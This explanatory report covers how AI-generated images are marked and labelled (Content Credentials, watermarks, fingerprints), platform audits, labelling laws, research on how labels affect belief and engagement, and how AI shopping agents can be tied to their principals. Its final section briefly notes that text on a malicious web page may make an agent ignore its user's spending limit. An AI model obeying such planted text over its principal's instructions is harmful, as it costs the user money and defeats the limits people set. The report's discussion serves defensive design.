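A watermark is a pattern in the picture that people can't see but matching software can detect. A good one survives cropping, colour changes and screenshots. It can hold very little information, so it may contain only an identifier, which software uses to look up the full record in an online database.

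A fingerprint is a number that software calculates from the picture and stores with the record. Unlike a hash, it changes only a little when the picture changes. Someone with a copy that has lost its record can recalculate the fingerprint and search for the closest match, much as a music app recognises a song from a short clip. A forger can't remove the fingerprint from the picture because it isn't stored there.

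| Mark | Where it sits | What it can show | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Credential | In the file, beside the picture | Which tool signed the file, and what signed edits followed | Screenshots and many uploads remove it |
| Watermark | In the picture itself | That a particular company's tool made or edited it, or which record belongs to it | People can sometimes remove or forge it, and only matching software can read it |
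| Fingerprint | In a database | Which stored record probably belongs to the picture | Matches are approximate, and the original must be in the database |

A watermark is easier to defeat when its design is public. Adobe has published its TrustMark system, so IPTC considers it useful against accidental loss but not against malicious removal. When designs are secret, however, a checker has to ask each company separately whether a picture carries its mark. Google's SynthID is becoming a partial exception, since OpenAI has said it will use it too.

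Someone could also try to discredit a genuine photograph by making a trivial edit with an AI tool that adds a watermark, then pointing to the watermark as evidence that the photograph is fake. A copy of the original in the database would expose the trick, if someone had put one there.

### One picture's journey to a feed

Google's Gemini attaches a C2PA record and adds a SynthID watermark to pictures it makes. Someone with no wish to hide a picture's origin can still lose the record before the picture reaches any social network, by taking a screenshot or sending the picture through an app that drops such data.

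If the record survives that far, the result depends on the platform, because companies write their marks in different ways and platforms look for different ones. In March 2026 IPTC compared them.

| Made with | Mark in the file | Instagram | LinkedIn | Pinterest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini | C2PA record, complex version | Apparently did not read it | Labelled | Missed |
| OpenAI | C2PA record, simpler version | Apparently did not read it | Labelled | Labelled |
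| Meta AI | Tag in ordinary photo metadata | Labelled some | Missed | Labelled |

The Gemini picture would therefore have been labeled on LinkedIn but not on Pinterest. LinkedIn would have shown a "cr" pin that opens the details, but the copy it displayed would no longer have contained the credential, so anyone who saved that copy and posted it elsewhere would have uploaded a file without one. The watermark might have survived, but it would have helped only if the next platform or a viewer had run Google's detector.

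Nobody involved tried to deceive anyone. As a simple improvement, IPTC recommends that AI companies write both kinds of mark into every file. Its managing director, Brendan Quinn, thinks platforms have the talent to adopt the standard and lack only the will.

### What the audits found

*Platforms fail to label and remove AI-generated and manipulated election content*, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, reports an early check of the easiest cases. The researchers searched five platforms for 12 AI images and videos that fact-checkers had already widely debunked, and easily found 154 posts that the platforms had neither removed nor properly labelled. They did not count the posts that platforms had dealt with, so their results don't give a failure rate.

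In October 2025 Washington Post reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials and posted it to eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials, according to *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Only YouTube labeled the video, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to see.

That test used a single clip. The same month, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported on 516 posts of AI images and videos across Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

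Indicator's higher figure doesn't contradict the Post's finding about lost records, because a platform can read a record, add its own label and discard the record. Some platforms don't add a label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main people behind the standard, told Indicator that platforms sometimes read the data only for internal purposes.

In March 2026 Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 new images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

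The 67% scores fit IPTC's table, in which LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised pictures from two of the three companies. The scores therefore depend heavily on which generators an auditor picks, and they don't measure what share of all AI content in a feed is labelled. That share may well be lower, because the auditor didn't try to remove the marks and used tools from companies that had promised to add them. A forger can take a screenshot or choose a generator that adds no marks. The Post found that even the version of Sora for software developers added neither Content Credentials nor a visible watermark. Patchy labelling may also mislead viewers into assuming that anything without a label is real.

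TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, according to C2PA (2026), which announced in July that TikTok had joined its steering committee. The total includes items that TikTok found through watermarks and items that creators labelled themselves. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many AI videos are on TikTok.

In August 2026, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, a joint project with the human rights group WITNESS, audited the detectors that 13 AI companies offer for checking whether a picture came from their own tools. Seven of the companies appeared to have no public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from the company's own generator. Someone with a suspicious picture would have to try each detector, and even if none recognised it, the picture could have come from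 a generator that has no detector.

### Cameras, phones and newsrooms

C2PA began certifying products in June 2025. By 14 May 2026 it had approved 54 products from 31 companies, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest.

Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony make cameras that can sign photographs, mostly expensive models for professionals. *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality* (Wondrasek, 2026) reports that Nikon revoked all its certificates because of a flaw in how a camera signed pictures, and had not restored the service by early 2026.

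Phones matter more for what the public sees. Google's Pixel 10 signs every photo by default, so its owner can use the credential to support a genuine photo. Samsung's Galaxy S25 adds credentials only to pictures made or edited with AI, so an ordinary Galaxy photo has no credential to support it, and neither does an AI picture that has lost its own.

Apple (2026) announced its own system in September, a "Reference" mode for the iPhone 18 Pro in which the camera's sensor signs what it captures and Apple's servers turn the data into a picture that nobody can alter. A viewer can compare this reference image with the published version to look for changes, as editors do with an original negative. Such comparisons exposed several of the doctored news photographs in the earlier cases.

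Photographers have to turn the mode on. At launch Apple did not offer it in China, and users in the EU could view reference images but not capture them. Hany Farid, a specialist in fake images at the University of California, Berkeley, expects adoption to be slow because people need a new phone and must choose to use the feature. But he told Axios (*Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage*, 2026) that Apple's decision to tackle the problem was symbolically significant. Apple also said it would support SynthID later in the year, but its announcement did not mention Content Credentials.

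The most quoted figure is that fewer than 1% of news images carry C2PA data. Wondrasek attributes it to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, but doesn't say how the institute counted, so it is best treated as a rough guess. If it is close, a missing credential is nearly meaningless, as in the first case calculated above.

Some news organisations sign regularly, including the French public broadcaster France Télévisions, which signs its daily news programme. A publisher's certificate costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars a year, but according to IPTC most of the expense comes from fitting signing into production. The systems that resize and deliver pictures for publishers' websites often strip the signed records unless someone changes the settings.

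In October 2026 the British government began a trial of content credentials on some of its own digital content. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* says the trial is meant to help the public, journalists and fact-checkers. They have to check a file with a separate tool such as Adobe's Inspect, which few people would find worthwhile for a routine post about a bank holiday. A reporter with a shocking video of a minister has much more reason to check. A forged video would have no government credential, but many genuine ones would also lack one because the trial covers only some official content.

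### What the law now requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, companies that provide AI generators must mark their output so that software can detect it. Those who use the generators must visibly label deepfakes and AI-written text they publish on matters of public interest.

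The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. According to a summary by another law firm, PLMJ, providers can use signed metadata and a watermark that is hard to remove, but fingerprints and logs are not enough by themselves. Providers who sign the code also promise to provide a public detector. The European Commission (2026) reports that the code had 266 signatories by 18 November, and that 103 of them had signed the section for providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

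The European rules accommodate older conventions. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, explains that creators of obviously artistic, satirical or fictional works can disclose deepfakes in a way that doesn't spoil the work. This seems close to Wheeler and Gleason's reasoning, since a reasonable audience already expects invention in such works. News organisations can publish AI-written text without a label if they apply their usual editorial review and someone takes responsibility for publishing it. People accept ghostwritten speeches on similar terms.

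Platforms are the weak point, since the audits found that many marks disappear there. The law firm Covington reported that under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a platform that only passes on other people's AI content has no duty to label it, although the draft encouraged platforms to preserve the marks. On that reading, Google must mark a picture made with Gemini, but Pinterest may ignore the mark when a user posts the picture there.

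California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires generators with more than a million monthly users to offer a detection tool and mark their output, in many cases visibly as well as in machine-readable form. Duties for large platforms and device makers follow in 2027 and 2028. State authorities can seek civil penalties but private individuals can't sue, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The August detector audit suggests that many companies were not ready, though it came only ten days after the law took effect.

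China moved earlier, and since September 2025 it has required both visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content. Platforms must check for the metadata and label any content that contains it. In April 2026 China's internet regulator warned three AI services run by ByteDance, which created TikTok, and ordered them to fix missing labels, according to Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026), a guide for advertisers.

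### Who asked for the marks, and who might suffer from them

Most of the pressure to adopt these marks comes from legislators, newsrooms and technology companies. IPTC, which promotes the technology, predicts that audiences will come to expect provenance information and grow suspicious of content without it. But browsers don't yet display credentials unless the user installs an extension. The public didn't campaign for email's sender checks either, but Gmail could impose those by rejecting mail that failed them. A social network that rejected every picture without a credential would lose nearly all its pictures, so marking has to spread much further before anyone can enforce it that way.

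Some people have good reason not to want their pictures to carry a record of their history. In Rzeczpospolita's *Odbudowa zaufania do AI, czy kolejne narzędzie inwigilacji?* (2026; roughly, "Rebuilding trust in AI, or another surveillance tool?"), Katarzyna Tarczyńska warned that the C2PA standard could also be used to track people. The standard doesn't require a photographer's name, but the time and place of a recording may be enough to identify someone who filmed police beating a person.

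Paul Reinitz, a consultant who used to work for Getty Images, says in IPTC's guide that "You can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity." He suggests that sources prove their identity to a news organisation, which then publicly signs the picture. The standard allows people to remove individual details from a record, but few tools can do this yet. IPTC therefore advises publishers to delete all earlier records and attach a new one containing only what they are willing to vouch for. Viewers then can't trace the picture's records back to the camera and have to trust the newsroom, which Habgood-Coote thinks has always been the source of trust in news photographs.

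This works for a witness who can find a newsroom willing to sign. Others may have to post the picture themselves, without a record. IPTC hopes that a missing record will one day be enough to warn viewers that a picture might not be trustworthy. If that happens, viewers won't be able to tell from a missing record whether a picture came from a forger or from a witness who deleted the record for safety.

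## What people say and do about labels on AI-generated media

Europe, California and China now require labels on some AI content, on the assumption that people want the labels and will use them. Surveys give good evidence that people want them, but whether people use them seems to depend on what they are looking at and how much they would lose by being fooled.

### What the surveys asked

Three polls from 2025 and 2026 found that large majorities want to know when content comes from AI, but each poll asked a different question. Pew Research Center's *Science Topline* (2025) gives the exact wording of the first. The survey company Verasight ran the second and reported it in *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support*. YouGov ran the third for the media-monitoring company Meltwater, which published it as *Trust in the Age of Generative AI* (2026).

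| Poll | Who answered | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 5,023 American adults | How important it is to you to be able to tell whether AI or people made pictures, video and text | 76% extremely or very important |
| Verasight, July and August 2025 | 1,509 American adults | Whether to require clear labels on content that AI generated or heavily modified | 71% in favour, 6% opposed |
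| Meltwater and YouGov, February and March 2026 | 9,869 adults in seven countries | How important it is to you that content states explicitly that AI created it | 86% important, 9% not important |

Pew asked about being able to tell whether media is AI-generated. Search Engine Journal's *Pew: Most Americans Want AI Labels, Few Trust Detection* treated this as wanting labels, but someone may want to be able to tell without wanting a notice on every picture. Verasight asked about making labels compulsory, and 23% of its respondents were neutral or unsure. YouGov asked whether governments should do more to regulate how people use and disclose generative AI in content, and at least 80% agreed in each country.

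The answer options also affect the totals, both for the importance of labels and for people's confidence in spotting AI content. Pew's 76% excludes the 17% who chose "somewhat important". Including them would bring the figure to 93%, higher than YouGov's. In Pew's survey, 12% were extremely or very confident that they could tell AI content from human work, or 47% counting those who were "somewhat confident". In YouGov's, 58% agreed that they could spot AI content.

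Meltwater sells tools for tracking a brand's reputation, and its report ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration, so it has an interest in persuading companies that their customers' trust is at risk. But its figures support the same conclusion as the others. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* cites an Ipsos poll in 30 countries in which 79% agreed that companies should have to disclose their use of AI.

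These questions did not mention that a label might be wrong, or that it might make people doubt something true. Pew came closer to testing how much people care by asking them to imagine that they had liked something, or found it helpful, and then learned that AI was behind it. Pew asked each question of about half the sample.

| What people imagined | Would think less of it | No change | Would think more of it |
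|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate's speech | 71% | 25% | 3% |
| An article on a news site they visit often | 56% | 36% | 7% |
| A painting | 49% | 48% | 3% |
| A treatment their doctor suggested | 45% | 41% | 13% |
| A customer service chat | 41% | 53% | 6% |
| A song | 38% | 58% | 3% |

Most people said they would like the song just as much. They reacted most harshly to the speech, although candidates have used human speechwriters for a century. Similarly, 53% of YouGov's respondents found AI acceptable in entertainment and 47% in product advertising, but only 21% in news reporting and 18% in political advertising.

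### What a label does to belief

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports an experiment that researchers at the London School of Economics ran in mid-2024. They tested a label on 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited by random sampling of postal addresses. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a statement that ChatGPT had generated it.

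The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. It also slightly reduced people's interest in learning more about the policy, but had no measurable effect on their support for the policy or their general concern about misinformation.

For *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it, although 92% of those who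 saw a label believed it.

The two experiments produced different results on accuracy, perhaps because the effect is small and the British sample was more than twice as large. The labels also differed, since "expert AI model" sounds like a recommendation, while the British label named a product that many people knew little about at the time. Labels did not make the text less persuasive in either experiment, so they may do little to weaken machine-written propaganda. This is less worrying when the argument for a policy is sound, because machine authorship does not make it less valid.

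*Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) tested ten designs for labels on pictures with 911 people, including a control group that saw no label. The labels made people more likely to believe that AI had made or edited the content, but did not significantly change whether they would like, comment on or share it. With about 83 people in each of the eleven groups, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

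A label's wording matters more if the aim is to stop people sharing. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises research that compared labels describing how content was made with labels warning that it might mislead. Both made people believe misleading posts less, but a label stating only that a post was AI-generated did little to change whether people intended to engage with it. The warnings were better at discouraging sharing, but someone first has to decide that a post is misleading, and software cannot tell that from a file's metadata.

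### When viewers take the label as a verdict

An AI label describes how a picture was made, not whether the claim beside it is true. A real photograph can carry a false caption, and a generated illustration can accompany an accurate report. In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested whether people judge the claim separately from how the image was made. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU 24 social media posts each. Half of the posts made true claims and half made false ones. Among both the true and the false posts, half of the images were made by AI and half by people. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels on all the AI images, and a third saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

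Labels helped participants reject false claims illustrated with AI images, the posts that legislators worry about most. Participants rejected 84.9% of these claims with labels and 82.1% without them. But those who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs.

Across all the posts, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their d′, the measure of skill used in the detection experiments, was 0.41, compared with 0.47 for people who saw no labels. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the experiment used an equal mix of the four kinds of post, unlike a real feed. Labels could do more harm than this experiment suggests where false captions on real photographs are much more common than AI fakes, and more good where AI fakes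 dominate.

Participants relied on the labels even when some were wrong. Those in the third group were more likely to take AI images that were missing their labels as support for a true claim. Most participants said people would lose trust in a labelling system that made even occasional mistakes, but they could not tell which of the labels they saw were wrong. Still, 75.7% of those who had seen labels wanted them on real social networks.

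The confusion also arises with text. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* reports an experiment by Teng Lin of the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, in which AI labels lowered trust in accurate science posts and raised it in false ones. Dislike of AI alone doesn't easily explain the increase. Perhaps some people see machines as more objective than people.

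### What happens to pictures without a label

The implied authenticity effect is the tendency for unlabelled items to seem more genuine when others are labelled. The idea comes from research on fact-checking. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines carried a warning, people believed the unmarked ones a little more, as if someone had checked them too.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), looked for the same thing in pictures. In April 2025 they showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 imitation posts, mostly on political subjects. Six had real news photographs and six had pictures that AI had generated or altered. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the six AI pictures, reading "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants rated how sure they were that the event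 in each picture had happened.

Either label lowered the ratings of the AI pictures that carried it by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 0.27 standard deviations. Ratings of pictures without a label rose by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations. The rise was 0.024 for genuine photographs, which was statistically significant, and 0.011 for unlabelled AI pictures, which was not.

The name makes the effect sound harmful, but here it seems mostly to have restored some belief in photographs that deserved it. The study was too small to be confident that the gain for AI pictures was really lower. Labels make people believe AI pictures less overall if

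share labelled × 0.09 > share unlabelled × gain for unlabelled AI pictures

For its labels to do any good, a platform needs to label about 11% of the AI pictures that people see if the gain is 0.011, or about 17% if it is the average of 0.019. In the March 2026 audit, Instagram labelled 14% of the test images, so it may have been close to that threshold, while LinkedIn and Pinterest, at 67%, were well above it. This assumes that people notice the labels and that the gain stays the same when fewer pictures carry one. The averages also don't show which pictures go unlabelled. Someone who wants to deceive will remove the marks, so the AI pictures that benefit from the effect will tend to be the worst ones.

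In the CISPA experiment, the added trust in unlabelled pictures did more obvious damage. Viewers who correctly took a missing label to mean that a photograph was real then believed its false caption.

### Marking genuine pictures instead

Publishers can also put a provenance label on a genuine picture, showing its Content Credentials. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026), in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, tested such labels on 6,114 people chosen to reflect the audiences of six major news sources in the United States, Britain and Norway. Each person judged six article previews with images. Some previews had one of three levels of provenance detail, and others had none. The details made the images seem more transparent and credible and increased trust in the news source.

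This gives publishers a reason to keep the records that make their photographs more credible. Creators whose AI videos lose viewers because of a label would rather not have one, and *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label content under EU law, points out that lower engagement could discourage people from disclosing. A forger can avoid an AI label by taking a screenshot, but would have to obtain or fake a newspaper's signature to pass as the newspaper.

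The two kinds of mark also differ in how useful they are while still rare. If 20% of the pictures in a feed come from AI and a third of those are labeled, an unlabeled picture still has about a 14% chance of being AI, so the missing label is only weak evidence that it is genuine. But if only 1% of genuine photographs carry a provenance label and 0.01% of AI pictures carry a stolen or forged one, seeing the label multiplies the odds that a picture is genuine by 100. A rare provenance label is therefore useful on the few pictures that have it, but it doesn't help viewers judge the rest.

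In Trattner's study, the details increased participants' trust in news images, which is desirable only if the images deserve it. A misleading photograph with a valid record might well have gained credibility in the same way, much as the padlock reassured customers of fraudulent shops. However, *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment by Feng and colleagues in which provenance information lowered trust, particularly in media that might be deceptive. A record of what someone did to a picture can make viewers more suspicious of it as well as less.

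### What people do with labelled posts

TikTok began asking creators to disclose realistic AI content in 2023, which let researchers study behaviour instead of survey answers. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) analysed engagement on the platform after the policy began and ran eight experiments. According to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, the analysis covered about a million posts, and those that disclosed AI received 7 to 8% fewer likes. Comments and shares were lower by a similar amount.

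TikTok's software decides who sees a post, so a fall in likes could partly reflect a smaller audience. Disclosure also reduced engagement in the experiments, which makes viewers' own reactions a more likely cause. Carney and colleagues rule out doubts about quality and a general dislike of AI as explanations. They attribute the drop to a weaker parasocial connection, the one-sided bond viewers feel with a creator, partly because the creator seemed to have put in less effort. The drop was smaller when disclosures pointed to the creator's effort.

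A video that would have had 1,000 likes without the label gets about 925 with it, so most of the people who would have liked it apparently either do not notice the label or do not mind it.

Labels have a much bigger effect when people are looking at them. Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes two online experiments by Freya Seeger, Michael Wessel and Christiane Lehrer of Copenhagen Business School, with almost 700 participants. The researchers kept each post the same and changed only the label, which credited a person, a person with AI's help, or AI alone.

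| Type of post | Emotional engagement with "AI-enhanced" label | Emotional engagement with "AI-generated" label |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional, such as a travel influencer's sunset | down about 24 points | down about 46 points |
| Informative, such as a product's features | down about 13 points | down about 27 points |

All four figures are percentage-point drops from the post that credited a person. People were more forgiving of a creator who had used AI to polish an emotional post if they learned this only after seeing the post, which made the drop about 13 points smaller. Late disclosure did not help when AI had made the whole post. These were reactions to mock-ups, so they are closer to stated demand than the TikTok likes are.

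Disclosure matters less when people don't expect a personal connection. TV Tech reports that the research company MediaScience tested four kinds of AI label on video advertisements and found no decline in any measure of performance, though more viewers realised that AI had made the ads. People already expect advertisements to be artificial, just as they expect models to be retouched.

Michigan State University's *Why consumers connect with AI influencers* describes participants who reported liking an influencer, trusting her or feeling that she understood them, even though they knew she was AI-generated. Because they knew, this is fairly good evidence of authenticity indifference. Yet only 28% of YouGov's respondents found AI acceptable in influencer marketing, so people who object to it in general may still like a particular AI influencer.

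The popularity of other AI content is weaker evidence that people accept it, because the audience may not know that AI made it. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) finds that AI-written posts on LinkedIn tend to attract more engagement, and cites an estimate that AI writes more than 40% of the site's long posts. Similarly, stream counts would show that people are happy with AI music only if the listeners knew it was made by AI.

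Posts that openly discuss AI video are slightly better evidence, because their readers can hardly miss the subject. Meltwater counted 275,000 mentions of AI video in March 2025 and 819,000 in February 2026. Interactions with them rose from 28 million to 184 million, or from about 100 per mention to 225. Some of these interactions were probably complaints, especially on Reddit, which produced 29% of the mentions and was the most hostile platform. The amount of AI video in circulation is even weaker evidence. Tubefilter's *TikTok's AI labels might not be effective* (2026) reports that labels have not slowed the flood of AI videos on TikTok, but people will post videos that cost almost nothing to make even if few viewers want them.

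### Opening labels, using filters and paying more

Very few people seem to use a label to find out more. Wessel told Sørensen that, by Meta's figures, about 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels, or roughly one in 17,000. More people may have read the labels, since that doesn't require clicking on them. Wessel also argues that many platforms deliberately make their labels easy to overlook. YouTube announced in May 2026 that it would move its labels to more visible places, below the player on ordinary videos and on top of the picture in Shorts. Comparing viewing before and after the change would test how many people had missed the labels.

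*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that 17 platforms gave users ways to recognise or control AI content, including labels, guidance and, on some, settings that change how much of it appears in the feed. TikTok has been testing such a setting. The share of users who switch one on and leave it on would be better evidence than any of the polls of how many people want to avoid AI content.

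Gartner's *Marketing Survey Finds 50% of Consumers Prefer Brands That Avoid Using GenAI* (2026) reports that half of 1,539 American consumers would rather buy from brands that keep generative AI out of their advertising and other public content. The finding does not show whether any of them would pay more for those brands, which would be better evidence.

Some companies are nevertheless betting that customers prefer real people in advertisements. PYMNTS's *When Everything Looks Like AI, Being Real Becomes the Advantage* describes an advertisement for the clothing brand Aerie in which a chatbot seemed to generate models who turned out to be real people. It became the brand's most-liked Instagram post, and sales in the last quarter of 2025 were 23% higher than a year earlier. But the campaign also starred the actress Pamela Anderson, and her fame or other factors may explain these results.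 A shop could learn more by selling the same jumper at slightly different prices with two sets of clearly labelled pictures, one AI-generated and one shot in a studio.

### Whether people will get used to labels

If people object to AI labels mainly because the technology is new, the penalty should shrink as they become familiar with it. The British experiment offers some support for this. Half of the participants first read a short explanation of generative AI, and the label lowered their ratings of the article's accuracy by less than it lowered the other half's. The published figures imply a penalty of about 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it.

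But comparisons over time show no sign that the effect of labels is declining. In December 2023, Wittenberg and colleagues found that an "AI-generated" label on an image post lowered Americans' belief in it by 0.14 standard deviations. Sixteen months later, Pawelczyk and colleagues found a drop of 0.27 in Germany. The increase may not be real, because the two studies used different pictures in different countries, and only the German one mixed in genuine photographs. Raj and colleagues also found that the penalty for creative writing persisted across their 16 experiments.

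People can also get used to a label by no longer noticing it. Chen and colleagues cite research in which fake-news warnings helped only briefly before people's partisan bias returned. All of the AI-label experiments described here tested people once, usually with a label that was new to them, so they cannot show how people respond after scrolling past the same label thousands of times. Website visitors learned to ignore banner ads, and people might learn to ignore AI labels if half the posts in their feed carry one.

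### Where checking a label is worth the trouble

The rule for when checking is worthwhile helps explain why so many people ask for labels and so few open them. In the earlier example, a video has a 30% chance of being fake, and being fooled would cost a viewer ten cents' worth of embarrassment or wasted time. If platforms label a third of such fakes, looking for a label is worth 0.3 × $0.10 × 0.33, or about one cent. A one-second glance costs 0.4 cents at Herley's hourly rate, so it is worthwhile. Opening the label and reading the details for 30 seconds costs 12 cents, so it may be sensible for a viewer to want labels but never open one.

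Many people lose nothing by being wrong about whether AI made a song or a funny clip, so a label is of no use to them even if it takes no effort to check. Indifference should be common here, and most of Pew's respondents said that their opinion of such media would not change. A personal post is different because part of what viewers get from it is the feeling that somebody shared a real moment. An AI label takes that feeling away without any further checking, which fits the steep falls in the Copenhagen experiments.

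Viewers will probably check media actively when a mistake would cost them money. If someone is about to spend $60 on used shoes and there is a 10% chance that the seller generated the photographs, a check that catches a third of such fakes would save them about $2 on average, unless the marketplace refunds buyers. That saving is worth about eight minutes of their time. The same reasoning applies to rental flats, charity appeals and insurance claims. Experiments so far have concentrated on news and social media, where viewers have little at stake.

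Chen and colleagues found a hint of this pattern among 105 students who rated AI images with labels of varying detail. The students found more detailed labels clearer and more informative, but the added detail did not change what they said they would do. Their answers did change with the subject of the image. They were more inclined to look for further information about images of protests, police and robot troops, and more inclined to "like" portraits and images of mountains and animals. The differences were small, 0.19 and 0.39 points on five-point scales, and the students had no money at stake.

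The rule predicts that people will do little checking of news and politics, even though a forgery there can do a lot of harm to people other than the viewer. Viewers can still reasonably support a law that makes somebody else do the work. Many are also thinking of other people. In YouGov's poll, 87% worried that they or others would be unable to tell what was real, although 58% thought they could spot AI content themselves. One participant in the CISPA team's discussion groups feared that a fake would one day badly mislead a grandmother. That person might never need a label but would still have good reason to want one for her.

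## How an AI agent's action can be traced to someone who answers for it

A viewer who ignores the label on an AI video usually loses nothing, but a shop that ships goods because an AI agent ordered them, or a bank that pays for them, can lose the full price. Shops and banks also have computers that can check a record with every order, so checking doesn't take up their attention as it does a viewer's.

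An order can come from a real agent acting for a real customer and still be one that the customer never allowed. People can correct a false picture after it is published, but a shop has to decide whether to accept an order before it ships the goods. A copy of a signed photograph does no harm, but a shop that accepts a copy of a signed order may charge the customer twice.

### Buying one pair of shoes

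Suppose Ana tells a shopping agent to buy running shoes in her size for no more than $120. She is the principal, the person the agent acts for.

| What happens | What the other side needs to know | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens a shop's website | Which agent is this? | A signed web request |
| It logs in and fills a basket | Is it acting for Ana, and what did she allow? | A credential that states her limits |
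| It pays $110 | Did Ana agree to this item at this price? | A signed payment mandate |
| Ten pairs arrive | Who pays for the mistake? | The records above, read alongside the law and the shop's terms |

If the agent uses Ana's password, the shop's records show only Ana. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested that purchases might merit an identifier that links the action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company running it.

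### Signing the request

Websites usually recognise agents by the name they announce or the internet address they come from. Anyone can copy a name, and companies that rent cloud computers often share or inherit addresses. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a signature much like DKIM, which mail systems use to sign email. The proposal, usually called Web Bot Auth, works in four steps.

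1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address.
2. When Ana's agent asks the shop for a page, it signs the request and attaches that web address. The signature covers at least the name of the shop's site and has an expiry time, ideally within 24 hours.
3. The shop fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. The shop can then count, limit, allow or block requests from that operator's address.

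A valid signature shows only that somebody holding a key published at that address signed the request. It does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is honest or whether Ana authorised it. The minimum signature doesn't cover the order's contents, so someone who intercepted a request could attach its signature to a different order at the same shop until the signature expired. This matters little for agents that only read pages, which account for most automated traffic. An agent that buys things should also sign the order details, which the draft allows but does not require.

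Stolen keys are another weakness. The operator can take a key down, but a shop that has stored a copy may keep accepting it until the copy expires.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which also publishes the DMARC specification, is working on an official standard. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth* gives the working group's targets as April 2026 for submitting the main specifications for approval and August for operating guidance. The IETF approved the group's charter only in October 2025, and by September 2026 the protocol was still a working draft. A related IETF draft would let operators publish a card giving their agent's purpose and how many requests to expect from it. The group's work does not cover identifying an agent's user, so even a finished standard would not identify Ana to the shop.

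### Stating what the agent may do

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how a person could give an agent permission to act. It builds on OAuth 2.0, the protocol that lets a calendar app read your airline bookings without your password, and OpenID Connect, which adds proof of who logged in. Ana would log in to an identity provider, register her agent and sign a delegation token, a digital record that identifies her and the agent, lists what the agent may do and gives an expiry date. The shop would check all of this before taking the order.

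The agent's record can also list what it can't do. South and colleagues imagine a medical portal that gives a doctor's agent a patient's whole file, including a video that the agent can't process. The agent diagnoses the patient from the text alone, and the doctor overlooks its standard caveat. If the agent's record had shown that it could read only text, the portal could have requested a human review of the video.

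Writing good limits is hard. An AI model may misread Ana's instruction not to spend too much, and text on a malicious web page may cause the model to ignore it. Ordinary software can enforce a spending cap or a list of approved shops whatever the model does, but nobody can list every task an agent might reasonably perform. South and colleagues suggest that an AI model turn Ana's instructions into strict rules, which she checks before other software enforces them. For a flight, they suggest that the booking service store her card and enforce the cap, so that she never has to put her card number in the agent's instructions.

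Agents can also pass work to other agents. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (November 2026) describes credentials that use cryptography to prevent an agent from giving a helper wider permissions than its own. But an AI model may have chosen the original permissions, and the cryptography will enforce them even if they were a bad choice.

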